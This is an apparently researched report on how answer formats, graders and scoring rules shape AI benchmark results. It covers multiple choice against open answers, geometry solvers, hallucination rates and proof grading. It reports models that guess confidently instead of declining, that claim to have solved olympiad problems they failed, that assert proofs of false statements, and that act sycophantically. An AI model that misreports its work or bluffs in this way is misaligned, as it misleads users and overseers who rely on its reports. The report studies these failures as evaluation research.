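| Model | Options | Options, chance-corrected | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
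| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

Across all six models the gap was 20 to 39 points, but some of it came from faulty answer keys. The problems were variations on 67 templates, and an audit found defects in the keys of 19. A model that calculates the right answer to such a problem loses marks, while a model that chooses from a list can still pick the keyed option. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the keyed option on 94.5% of all problems, so it must have done so on at least 80% of the faulty ones. When Ran and colleagues removed the faulty templates, computed scores rose by 6 to 18 points and multiple-choice scores by 2 to 6, which narrowed the gap to 12–27 points. Their headline range of 12 to 39 points combines the results with and without the faulty keys.

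The models' written answers explain part of the remaining difference. When a model's program was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice format and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not on the list. The open format was also stricter on problems with several parts, because the program had to get every quantity right, while the multiple-choice format required only one letter for all of them.

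Writing a program is an extra burden, but it probably matters little for the stronger models. On a separate set of 436 problems that Ran and colleagues built, each capable model's score when writing a program was within about 3 points of its score when working in prose. Unclear wording could matter more, since a list of options can reveal which unit or assumption the question's author intended. Ran and colleagues screened their own problems for ambiguity, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning computed 97.6% of those answers correctly. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the high score suggests that some of the remaining gap on the older set comes from the problems rather than the models' ability to calculate.

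### Recognising an answer and producing it

Pruning removes some of a model's weights so that it takes fewer resources to run. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned half the weights from Qwen3-8B and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages, using three formats. In the open format, the model wrote its answer without seeing any options. In the intermediate format, it wrote its answer after seeing the right one among three wrong ones. In the multiple-choice format, the researchers checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability, without having it write anything. Pruning removed 21% of the accuracy the model could lose in the open format, 10% in the intermediate format and 5% in the multiple-choice format.

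Wen and colleagues also followed individual questions that the full model had answered correctly in both the open and the multiple-choice format. The pruned model answered about 28% of them correctly only in multiple choice, ranging from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali. In these cases the first token of the right answer had typically slipped from most likely to third or fourth most likely, so a sampler that always takes the top token would miss it. When the researchers instead drew ten random samples per question, the right answer appeared at least once for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% for the full model, which suggests that the pruned model kept most of the knowledge but ranked the right answers lower.

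Answer options improved accuracy only when they included the right answer. Accuracy was 46.9% with no options, 42.2% with three wrong options and 75.8% with the right answer added. Someone who writes the options without knowing the right answer can't be sure of including it.

One example in *The Benchmark Illusion* suggests that strict grading may exaggerate the loss. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the pruned model's answer as wrong, but it is vague rather than false, since 1427 is in the 15th century.

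For *LongAudioSpan* (2026), Huang, Chu and colleagues wrote 1,080 questions about recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours, and posed each one with and without answer options. Language models graded the open answers from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. The table shows how often the two formats disagreed for five commercial models. It counts an open answer as a pass at 0.8 or above and as a failure at 0.2 or below, and leaves out the roughly 39% of pairs in which the open answer scored in between.

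| | Open answer passed | Open answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right option | 21% | 19% |
| Chose a wrong option | 6% | 15% |

Among these clear cases, models that chose the right option failed to give a good open answer almost half the time. Failures were most common on questions about when something happened. For example, the models were asked when the first customer testimonial began. All five picked 08:12 from the four times listed, but without the list their answers ranged from 01:14 to 08:44. Two quoted the testimonial's opening words correctly but gave the wrong time.

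Wrong options can also mislead, as in the 6% that went in the other direction. On a question that asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic alternative in multiple choice.

### When options lower the score

In some tests, the wrong answer options hurt a model's accuracy more than the right one helps it. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 60 written cases to triage, or sort by urgency. In one format, the model chose a letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within a few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to an emergency department. In the other, it gave advice in free text, and two language models decided which of the four levels the advice matched.

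Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, got 55.0% right with letters and 71.7% in free text. In all 14 cases it got right only in free text, it had chosen B when the right answer was C. To test whether the model favored the letter B, the researchers reassigned the letters in all 23 other possible ways and ran every case again. Accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to the free-text score. The model also tended to give the same advice when its letter changed, which rules out a simple preference for B. Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute the low score to an interaction between the original layout and the model's preference for certain recommendations.

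The same change of format had the opposite effect on the other two models. Gemma 3 12B fell from 81.7% with letters to 71.7% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did worse in free text, by 6.7 points, though with 60 cases that difference could be due to chance. Shuffling the letters made little difference to either.

The models probably represented the cases about equally well in both formats. A simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from a model's internal vectors for the case description whether the patient needed emergency care, whichever format the prompt asked for. This suggests that the formats affected how the model turned this information into an answer.

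A model that must answer with a letter also can't give conditional advice, such as going to an emergency department if blood pressure is above a certain level and otherwise seeing a doctor soon. Gemma 3 12B gave such advice in four free-text answers, and a clinician considered three of them appropriate.

Stronger models can show the effect too. In an earlier study, Fraile Navarro and other colleagues ran an emergency asthma case 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right answer in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they answered in free text. Two Claude models showed no such drop. A single case can show how large the effect may be, but it provides little evidence of how often it occurs.

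Models also appear more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's stated opinion, when questions come with answer options. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions from five tests, both with and without options. The table shows the four larger tests. BBQ tests for social bias, and higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | With options | Open answers | Difference (points) |
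|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

When the answer options were removed, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%. GPT-5.2 therefore looked less sycophantic than Opus 4.6 with the options and more sycophantic without them. Gringras suggests that the options show the model an agreeable answer it might not have produced on its own. The same could be true of TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are common misconceptions, but neither explanation was tested in the experiment.

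On MMLU, as on the news and audio tests, every model did better when it was given the options. On a test of knowledge, the options include a fact that the model may have trouble recalling. A model that gives in to a user's opinion isn't missing a fact, so seeing the right option helps less.

### Order and labels

A model's choice can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each answer appeared once in each position. GPT-4.1 mini did not choose the same answer in every rotation on 20% of questions, compared with 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. All four are small models, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

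Averages can hide this instability. When Llama-3.1-8B had to reason before answering, its accuracy became almost equal for all four positions of the right answer, but only because changes in different directions cancelled out. It still changed its choice on 53% of the questions.

Even the punctuation around the labels can matter. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about images, controlling for option order. It combined four kinds of label (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4) with four kinds of punctuation and three ways of separating the options, which gave 48 formats with the same meaning. On one test, LLaVA-OV moved from second-to-last place to first when the format changed, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points.

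Part of the cause is how software splits text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model is supposed to output, never appears in the prompt. Accuracy often fell in such formats. The extreme swings came from older models, but the format also affected newer ones. On one test, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format.

### How graders affect the comparison

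A program can grade a multiple-choice letter without error, but grading open answers takes more judgement. The strictest method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the reference. This works for a name or a whole number but rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". For mathematics, rule-based programs can recognise equivalent expressions. For most other subjects, the practical choice is a language model, which can compare the answer with a reference or judge it without one.

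Chandak and colleagues compared these methods on answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program established which answers were really right. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's π, which has the same form as chance correction:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

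| How the answers were graded | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares with a reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the question | 0.26 |

Giving the judge a reference answer made more difference than the size of the model, because without a reference the judge has to work out the answer itself. People graded answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models with a reference agreed with these graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Comparing an answer with a single reference works badly when a question has many right answers, such as "Name a prime number above 100".

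The last row of the table shows that choosing the correct option was a poor predictor of answering the same problem correctly without options. In 85% of the cases where the two formats gave different results, the model was right only with the options.

A poor grader can make a model appear to have lost knowledge. Hanna and Feng had models answer questions without seeing the options, then matched each answer to an option. Accuracy fell sharply when a program did the matching by wording and similarity of meaning. When a language model did it, accuracy on MMLU stayed within 0.3 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and fell 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

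These small losses are consistent with the larger gaps in other experiments. Hanna and Feng's language model had to pick one of the listed options, so a vague or slightly wrong answer could still lead it to the right one. A grader that only compares an answer with the reference can reject such an answer.

Grading errors may have contributed to the gap in Gringras's experiment, where a language model graded the open answers and a program read the letters chosen in the multiple-choice version. If the models were right on 85.4% of the open MMLU questions, a grader that wrongly rejected 11% of the right answers would produce the reported 76.2%. That error rate is plausible enough to leave the size of the gap in doubt. Some questions were also hard to answer without the options, and some open answers asked for missing information. Three of the 50 questions referred to the options in their wording,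 and excluding those questions reduced the gap for models used in the ordinary way from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

Grader error is a less likely explanation for the rise in Opus 4.6's sycophancy score. It could have raised the score from 42.1% to 75.0% only if the grader had accepted 57% of the sycophantic answers. A second model regraded 200 answers from another part of Gringras's study and agreed with the original grades 90% of the time, although the graders may have been more or less accurate on the sycophancy questions.

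For grading errors to explain the whole gap on the news questions, graders would have had to reject about 19% of the right answers. The three grading models came from different companies and all agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, so frequent misreadings are unlikely. But they all used the same reference answers, so an error in those would affect all three. One BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources put it at 10–12%. A chatbot that accurately reported the figure from an English source would be wrong according to the reference answer.

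### From a multiple-choice score to open use

Multiple-choice results are most useful for comparing models that differ widely in ability. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the ability of 189 models from their answers to 31,554 multiple-choice questions, including which wrong options they chose. They compared their ranking with one from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two open-ended answers. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

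Models with similar scores can still swap ranks when the answer options are removed. On the atmospheric problems, DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points with options and lost to it by 6 when both had to compute the answer. Several models moved significantly in the rankings when Chandak and colleagues graded open answers instead, and Rosenthal and colleagues report only a weak correlation between rankings with and without options on the image tests. The order in the news study may have stayed stable partly because its chatbots differed so much, with scores from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main experiment.

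A multiple-choice score is a poor estimate of how often a model will be right without options. No fixed adjustment would correct it, because the gap ranged from a few points to almost 40 on tests of knowledge and calculation and was reversed on sycophancy. Even a score close to 100% can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% on the atmospheric problems with options and 60.0% without them, though faulty answer keys may account for part of the difference.

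Choosing the right option on a single question is weak evidence that a model could have produced the answer without options. In the audio experiment, the models' open answers averaged 54 out of 100 on questions they had got right with options and 34 on questions they had got wrong. In a random pair with one question from each group, the open answer was better on the question they had got right only 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean that the choice carried no information about the open answer.

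Some real tasks have a fixed list of answers, and a multiple-choice test suits them. Dana is either eligible for the heating allowance or not, so a test on similar cases with the same two labels would be informative if the score is corrected for a 50% guessing rate. The question of how much money Dana should receive has no such list, and a model that can pick the right amount out of four may still calculate the wrong one when an official asks for the figure.

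## Guessing, declining and how scores treat them

A system that cannot work out Dana's allowance can report that it has no answer or guess a figure. An official would much rather know that the system has no answer, but most tests score that response zero, the same as a wrong figure. On a multiple-choice test, a guess may even earn a mark.

### Visible and silent failures

A failure is visible if the system reports that it has no answer, and silent if it gives a wrong answer that looks like any other. A solver can fail visibly because a missing bracket in the translation causes a syntax error, or because the search takes too long and times out. A theorem prover may report "undetermined", and some solvers also stop when two premises contradict each other. These messages help the official decide what to do next. After a syntax error, the translation has to be redone, while "undetermined" may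 mean that a document is missing from the file.

A language model usually answers even when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The only warning was that the answers differed, which a user who asked once would not have seen.

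Solvers can also fail without reporting an error. If a model writes "or" instead of "and" in Dana's Rule 1, the resulting wrong approvals look like correct ones. Such errors can far outnumber reported ones, as they did in Chen's StrategyQA experiment, and retrying after an error message can create more of them.

### What random guesses do to a solver's score

Suppose a pipeline has an execution rate of 80% and an execution accuracy of 95% on a test with three possible answers. It derives the right answer to 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the questions. If it picks an answer at random whenever the solver fails, its expected score becomes

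0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 1/3 ≈ 83%

Two measures distinguish these cases. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers instead of declining, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 questions.

| | Declines when the solver fails | Guesses when the solver fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 827 |
| Wrong | 40 | 173 |
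| Declined | 200 | 0 |
| Coverage | 80% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy | 95% | 83% |

Guessing raises the score by 7 points but more than quadruples the number of wrong answers. It also removes the list of 200 cases that an official could have checked by hand. Selective accuracy is not enough alone either, since a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines all the others gets 100%.

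A language model that always picks an option gets some questions right by luck, but a solver that declines to answer does not, so researchers have a reason to add random guesses for the solver. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke did this for malformed translations when they compared chain of thought with solvers. The guesses hardly change the score of a model that rarely writes a malformed translation, but they can add many points for one that often does.

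### Geometry problems scored in two ways

Research on school geometry shows how much this matters, because it usually reports scores both with and without answer options. Geometry3K contains 3,002 textbook problems, 601 of them for testing. Each has a short text, a diagram and four options, and most ask for a length or an angle. PGPS9K extends the collection to 9,022 problems.

*Inter-GPS* (2021) introduced Geometry3K and a symbolic system to solve its geometry problems. One program translates the text into formal statements, and another finds the lines, circles and symbols in the diagram. The solver then applies theorems from a list of 17, such as the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180°, until it has equations that determine the unknown value. If it finds a value, it picks the closest of the four options. If it finds none within the step limit, it picks one at random, which the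 paper justifies as making the comparison with neural networks fair.

Inter-GPS scored 57.5% in this way. When the researchers withheld the diagrams, it still scored 25.4%. Fewer than 1% of the problems can be solved from the text alone, so almost all of that score was luck. The paper also reports that Inter-GPS did better than people recruited online, who scored 56.9%. They could guess too, so comparing the scores may be fair, but it doesn't show that the system worked out more answers than they did.

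Later papers call this kind of score "choice". *A Survey of Deep Learning for Geometry Problem Solving* (2025) defines it as the share of problems for which a system selects the correct option, choosing at random if it has no answer. The other score, "completion", requires the system to produce the value itself. PGPSNet, from *A Multi-Modal Neural Geometric Solver with Textual Clauses Parsed from Diagram* (2023), is a neural network that writes a short program to calculate the answer. According to *Pi-GPS* (2025), PGPSNet's completion score counts the first program in its ranked list that runs. A program that crashes therefore doesn't lower the score if the next one runs and gives the correct answer.

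The table compares PGPSNet with symbolic systems and two general-purpose models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2. The figures for GPT-5.2 and BiNSGPS come from *BiNSGPS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), which introduces SD-GPS. The middle column adds a guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right, on every Geometry3K problem the system failed to complete.

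| System | Geometry3K completion | Completion plus guesses | Geometry3K choice | PGPS9K completion | PGPS9K choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-GPS | 43.4% | 57.6% | 57.5% | – | – |
| PGPSNet | 65.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 70.4% |
| Pi-GPS | 70.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 61.4% | 69.8% |
| AutoGPS | 75.4% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 75.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.9% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 73.0% | 79.8% |
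| SD-GPS | 86.4% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| BiNSGPS | 90.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 90.1% | 92.7% |

For Inter-GPS, Pi-GPS, AutoGPS and Kimi-K2.5, random guessing accounts for the whole gap between choice and completion scores on Geometry3K, to within 0.2 points. About 85 of Inter-GPS's roughly 346 correct choices would have been lucky guesses. Guessing inflates the scores of weak systems more than those of strong ones, so choice scores understate progress. From Inter-GPS to BiNSGPS, completion scores rose by 47 points and choice scores by 38. The Inter-GPS baseline is uncertain because Wang, Wang and colleagues list higher Geometry3K scores for it (50.6% for completion and 63.5% for choice) than the other table does.

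BiNSGPS gained more from the four answer options than guessing would explain, because it uses them to detect errors. If the solver's value matches none of the options, a language model looks for a mistake in the formal statements or the derivation. This check isn't possible when someone needs to find an unknown length and has no list of candidate answers.

Even a completion score can include answers that no solver derived. When BiNSGPS's solver gets stuck, the language model proposes additional facts. The solver flags these only if they conflict with the facts it already has, so a false but consistent proposal can become a premise. After a fixed number of rounds, the language model answers the question directly. Without the language model's corrections, proposals and direct answers, completion on Geometry3K falls from 90.5% to 73.3%. In SD-GPS, a language model also suggests intermediate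 results, but the solver discards any that it cannot verify from the premises. If it still finds no answer, the procedure ends with "unresolved". SD-GPS scores 4 points lower than BiNSGPS on Geometry3K, but its answers have a better guarantee as long as the translation is faithful.

Most of the remaining difficulty lies in translating problems into formal statements. In *Euclid-Omni* (2026), a newer symbolic solver solved 99% of the 601 test problems when given ready-made formal statements with several errors corrected. Kimi-K2.5 got 82.9% of the problems right when it answered directly, but only 28.5% when it had to write the formal statements for SD-GPS's solver. Guessing at random on the problems it failed would raise that 28.5% to about 46%.

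*Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026) removes the reward for lucky guesses with a stricter scoring rule, which counts an answer only if the symbolic engine derives it and it matches the reference. The rule still gives zero to both wrong answers and admitted failures, so the score measures how often the system succeeds but not how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting failure.

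### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring encourages language models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If two models are equally likely to be right on each question, one that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than one that declines when it is uncertain.

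Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions may still lead the model to score a partly false answer above "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues trace many wrong answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a person's birthday cannot tell it from the other 364 dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid these mistakes by declining to answer, but later training aimed at high test scores does little to encourage this.

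A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs w points and declining earns zero, the expected score for answering is

p − w(1 − p)

This is above zero when

p > w / (1 + w)

A test should therefore set the penalty w to t/(1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t. A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, 3 points gives 75%, and 9 points gives 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) With four options, a penalty of one third of a point cancels the average gain from blind guessing, so Inter-GPS's random choices would have added nothing to its expected score.

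In Dana's case, suppose each wrong decision costs the city as much as nine right ones save. The system should then decide only the cases in which it has more than a 90% chance of being right, and leave the rest to an official. This works only if the system's confidence is accurate. If it were 95% confident but right only 70% of the time, it would still decide those cases, and the city would lose money on average.

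Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions and comparing a model's answers at several thresholds. They want this in the main tests, because a separate test of false statements has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. The calculation is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much test scoring contributes to the behaviour of current models, since developers also train them on other goals.

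### Wrong guesses by leading models

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test that does penalise wrong answers. Their company, Artificial Analysis, asks models short factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering, without answer options or web search, and tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right value is 24.8, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

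The company defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and got the other one wrong would have a rate of 100%.

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The rates for the Gemini models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and those for GPT-6.2 come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort.

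| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | – | – | – |

The last two columns are estimates that ignore partly correct answers. Carbon got 58% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, which is about 4.6% of all questions. It therefore answered about 62.6% of the questions and was right on 58/62.6, or 93%, of those. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 is also an estimate, derived from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

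Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Of the three with known accuracy, Opus 5.5 was right most often, so it ranks first under right-or-wrong scoring. But it was wrong on about 17% of all questions, compared with 5% for Carbon and 2% for Argon. Carbon overtakes it once the penalty reaches about 0.6 points, and Argon overtakes Carbon at about 4 points. For someone who needs 90% confidence, the correct ranking is the reverse of the one that right-or-wrong scoring gives.

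Argon's low rate also shows that language models do not have to guess whenever they lack an answer. Rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% at its release in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate then rose to 59%.

Artificial Analysis now includes this behaviour in its general ranking of models. In the version introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the total and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed, because a wrong guess now lowers the score for avoiding wrong guesses, though a right one still raises the score for accuracy.

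### Checks that withhold answers

Developers can also add checks around a model to catch doubtful answers. Two common checks are voting, which runs the model several times and keeps the most frequent answer, and self-correction, in which the model reviews its own output. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) describes a benchmark of six such checks, in which voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy.

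Suppose a model extracts one record from each of 1,000 application forms and gets 900 right. A vote flags 100 records as doubtful, of which 70 really are wrong, and the system withholds all 100. Selective accuracy rises from 90% to about 97%, because 870 of the 900 remaining records are right. But the system now releases 870 correct records instead of 900, 30 wrong ones still get through, and somebody has to process the 100 withheld records by hand.

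Voting across runs cannot correct an error that the model makes every time, such as misreading an unusual date format. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but the most common answer may still be wrong. Checking for disagreement is therefore much more worthwhile where people can handle the withheld cases than where every case needs an immediate answer.

InfoQ found that deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules, did better than paid models. It recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy, fixing problems in the initial extraction before adding more checks, and replacing generation with lookups where possible. For example, a program can look up the benefit office for Dana's postcode in a table instead of having a model generate the name. If the postcode isn't in the table, the lookup fails visibly. But if the model misread the postcode as another valid one, the lookup returns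 the wrong office without warning.

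## Grading every step instead of the final answer

A test that marks only final answers gives a lucky derivation the same score as a sound one. Suppose a city pays single residents $30 a month from October to March, so Dana should get $180. A model counts five months instead of six and uses the couples' rate of $36, but still gets $180 because the two errors cancel. For a couple who should get $216, the same miscount gives only $180.

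A derivation can also avoid false statements and still leave its answer unproved. Consider the largest constant C for which

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

holds for all real numbers a, b and c. A model might try a = b = c = 1/2, get 3√2/2 (about 2.12) and give that as the answer. It is right, but a single trial shows only that C cannot be larger. Other values might have made the sum smaller. A proof treats the three square roots as the lengths of arrows laid end to end, whose total length is at least the straight-line distance from start to finish. That distance is never less than 3√2/2.

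### Answers and steps in 2025

The inequality comes from the training set of IneqMath, which Sheng, Lyu and colleagues built to measure how often this happens and describe in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025). (The published question and solution both have ">" where they need "≥", since a = b = c = 1/2 gives equality.) The test set has 200 new problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. The answer to each is a constant or the relation between two expressions, and the instructions require rigorous steps.

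Five language-model judges graded each solution. One compared the final answer with the reference, and the other four each checked the steps for one type of flaw: conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing justifications, improper rounding or arithmetic errors. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five. On solutions that people had labelled, the answer judge was always right, three of the step judges were right 91% to 96% of the time, and the arithmetic judge was right 71% of the time.

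| Model | Right answer | Right answer and all steps passed | Share of right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| Average of 29 models | 43.0% | 5.0% | 12% |

Of these models, Grok 3 mini had the most right answers but the smallest share whose reasoning held up. The judges found missing justifications, the most common fault, in 85% of solutions on average, and generalising from examples in 60%. They found arithmetic errors in only 7%. The low figures in the third column therefore mostly reflect incomplete arguments, whose unjustified steps may still be true.

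In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade whole proofs. Each of 11 models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. The four graders had been on national olympiad teams or in the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each problem out of seven, with partial credit for real progress.

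The best model on the USAMO problems, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems were public, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Seven models scored below 5%. Many of the same models did well on contests that ask only for a number. Most USAMO problems have no short answer to guess, so these scores don't measure how often models reach a right answer through a bad derivation, but they show that a high score on numerical answers implied little about a model's ability to write proofs.

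Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always wrote that they had solved it. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

### How far the gap has closed

A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). Three language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The problems were different from those of 2025, but a rise from 30% to 98% is too large for a change in difficulty to explain.

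Research problems are harder to grade because they have no official marking scheme. In October 2026, thirty expert reviewers met to grade anonymised AI proofs of ten problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026), the project that organised the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven at a cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls the same model many times and checks its work, solved nine at a cost of $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with public weights, made major errors in every proof it submitted. Wrong proofs received negative marks, so they scored worse than submitting nothing.

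Expert grading still leaves some doubt. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) gave the best result from the previous round as "six or seven" out of ten. According to Scientific American, the reviewers accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, as journals do, and some proofs were borderline.

The strongest models have also become less likely to claim success when they have failed. Dekoninck and colleagues test this with BrokenArXiv, in which a model must try to prove a statement that recent research has shown to be false. One such statement is that, in some finite group of odd order, the chance that two randomly chosen elements give the same product in either order is exactly 1/17. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to check whether the model claims one. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved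 a false statement, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for questions with a short answer. It looks at right answers that a model reached by guessing, searching or fitting a remembered formula when the question called for a derivation. A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers, depending on which model produced them.

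Counting only right answers reached without such a shortcut can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 gave slightly more right answers than Kimi K3, 48.1% to 46.9%. But the panel flagged 21% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 11% of Kimi K3's. Without those, Kimi K3 leads 41.7% to 38.0%.

These rates could be too low or too high. Experts with doctorates in mathematics, physics or chemistry labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, without knowing the panel's verdicts. The panel agreed with them on about 75% of the solutions and found 61% of the shortcuts they had marked. Because the panel missed the other 39%, Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. But the published figures imply that the experts had passed about a third of the solutions the panel flagged, and these false alarms offset most of the misses.

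A shortcut can also be a valid argument. In one example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model skipped the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six primes together proves the answer correct. The share of right answers without adequate justification is therefore probably lower than the share with a shortcut.

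Telling models not to use shortcuts removed some good answers as well as bad ones. The strictest instruction let the model decline when it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined 27.3% of the questions. The share of questions it answered correctly without a shortcut also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Among correct answers, the share with a shortcut dropped from about 19% to 6%. Someone who intends to rely on the derivation may accept fewer correct answers in exchange for that drop.

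### Valid steps and the real reasons for an answer

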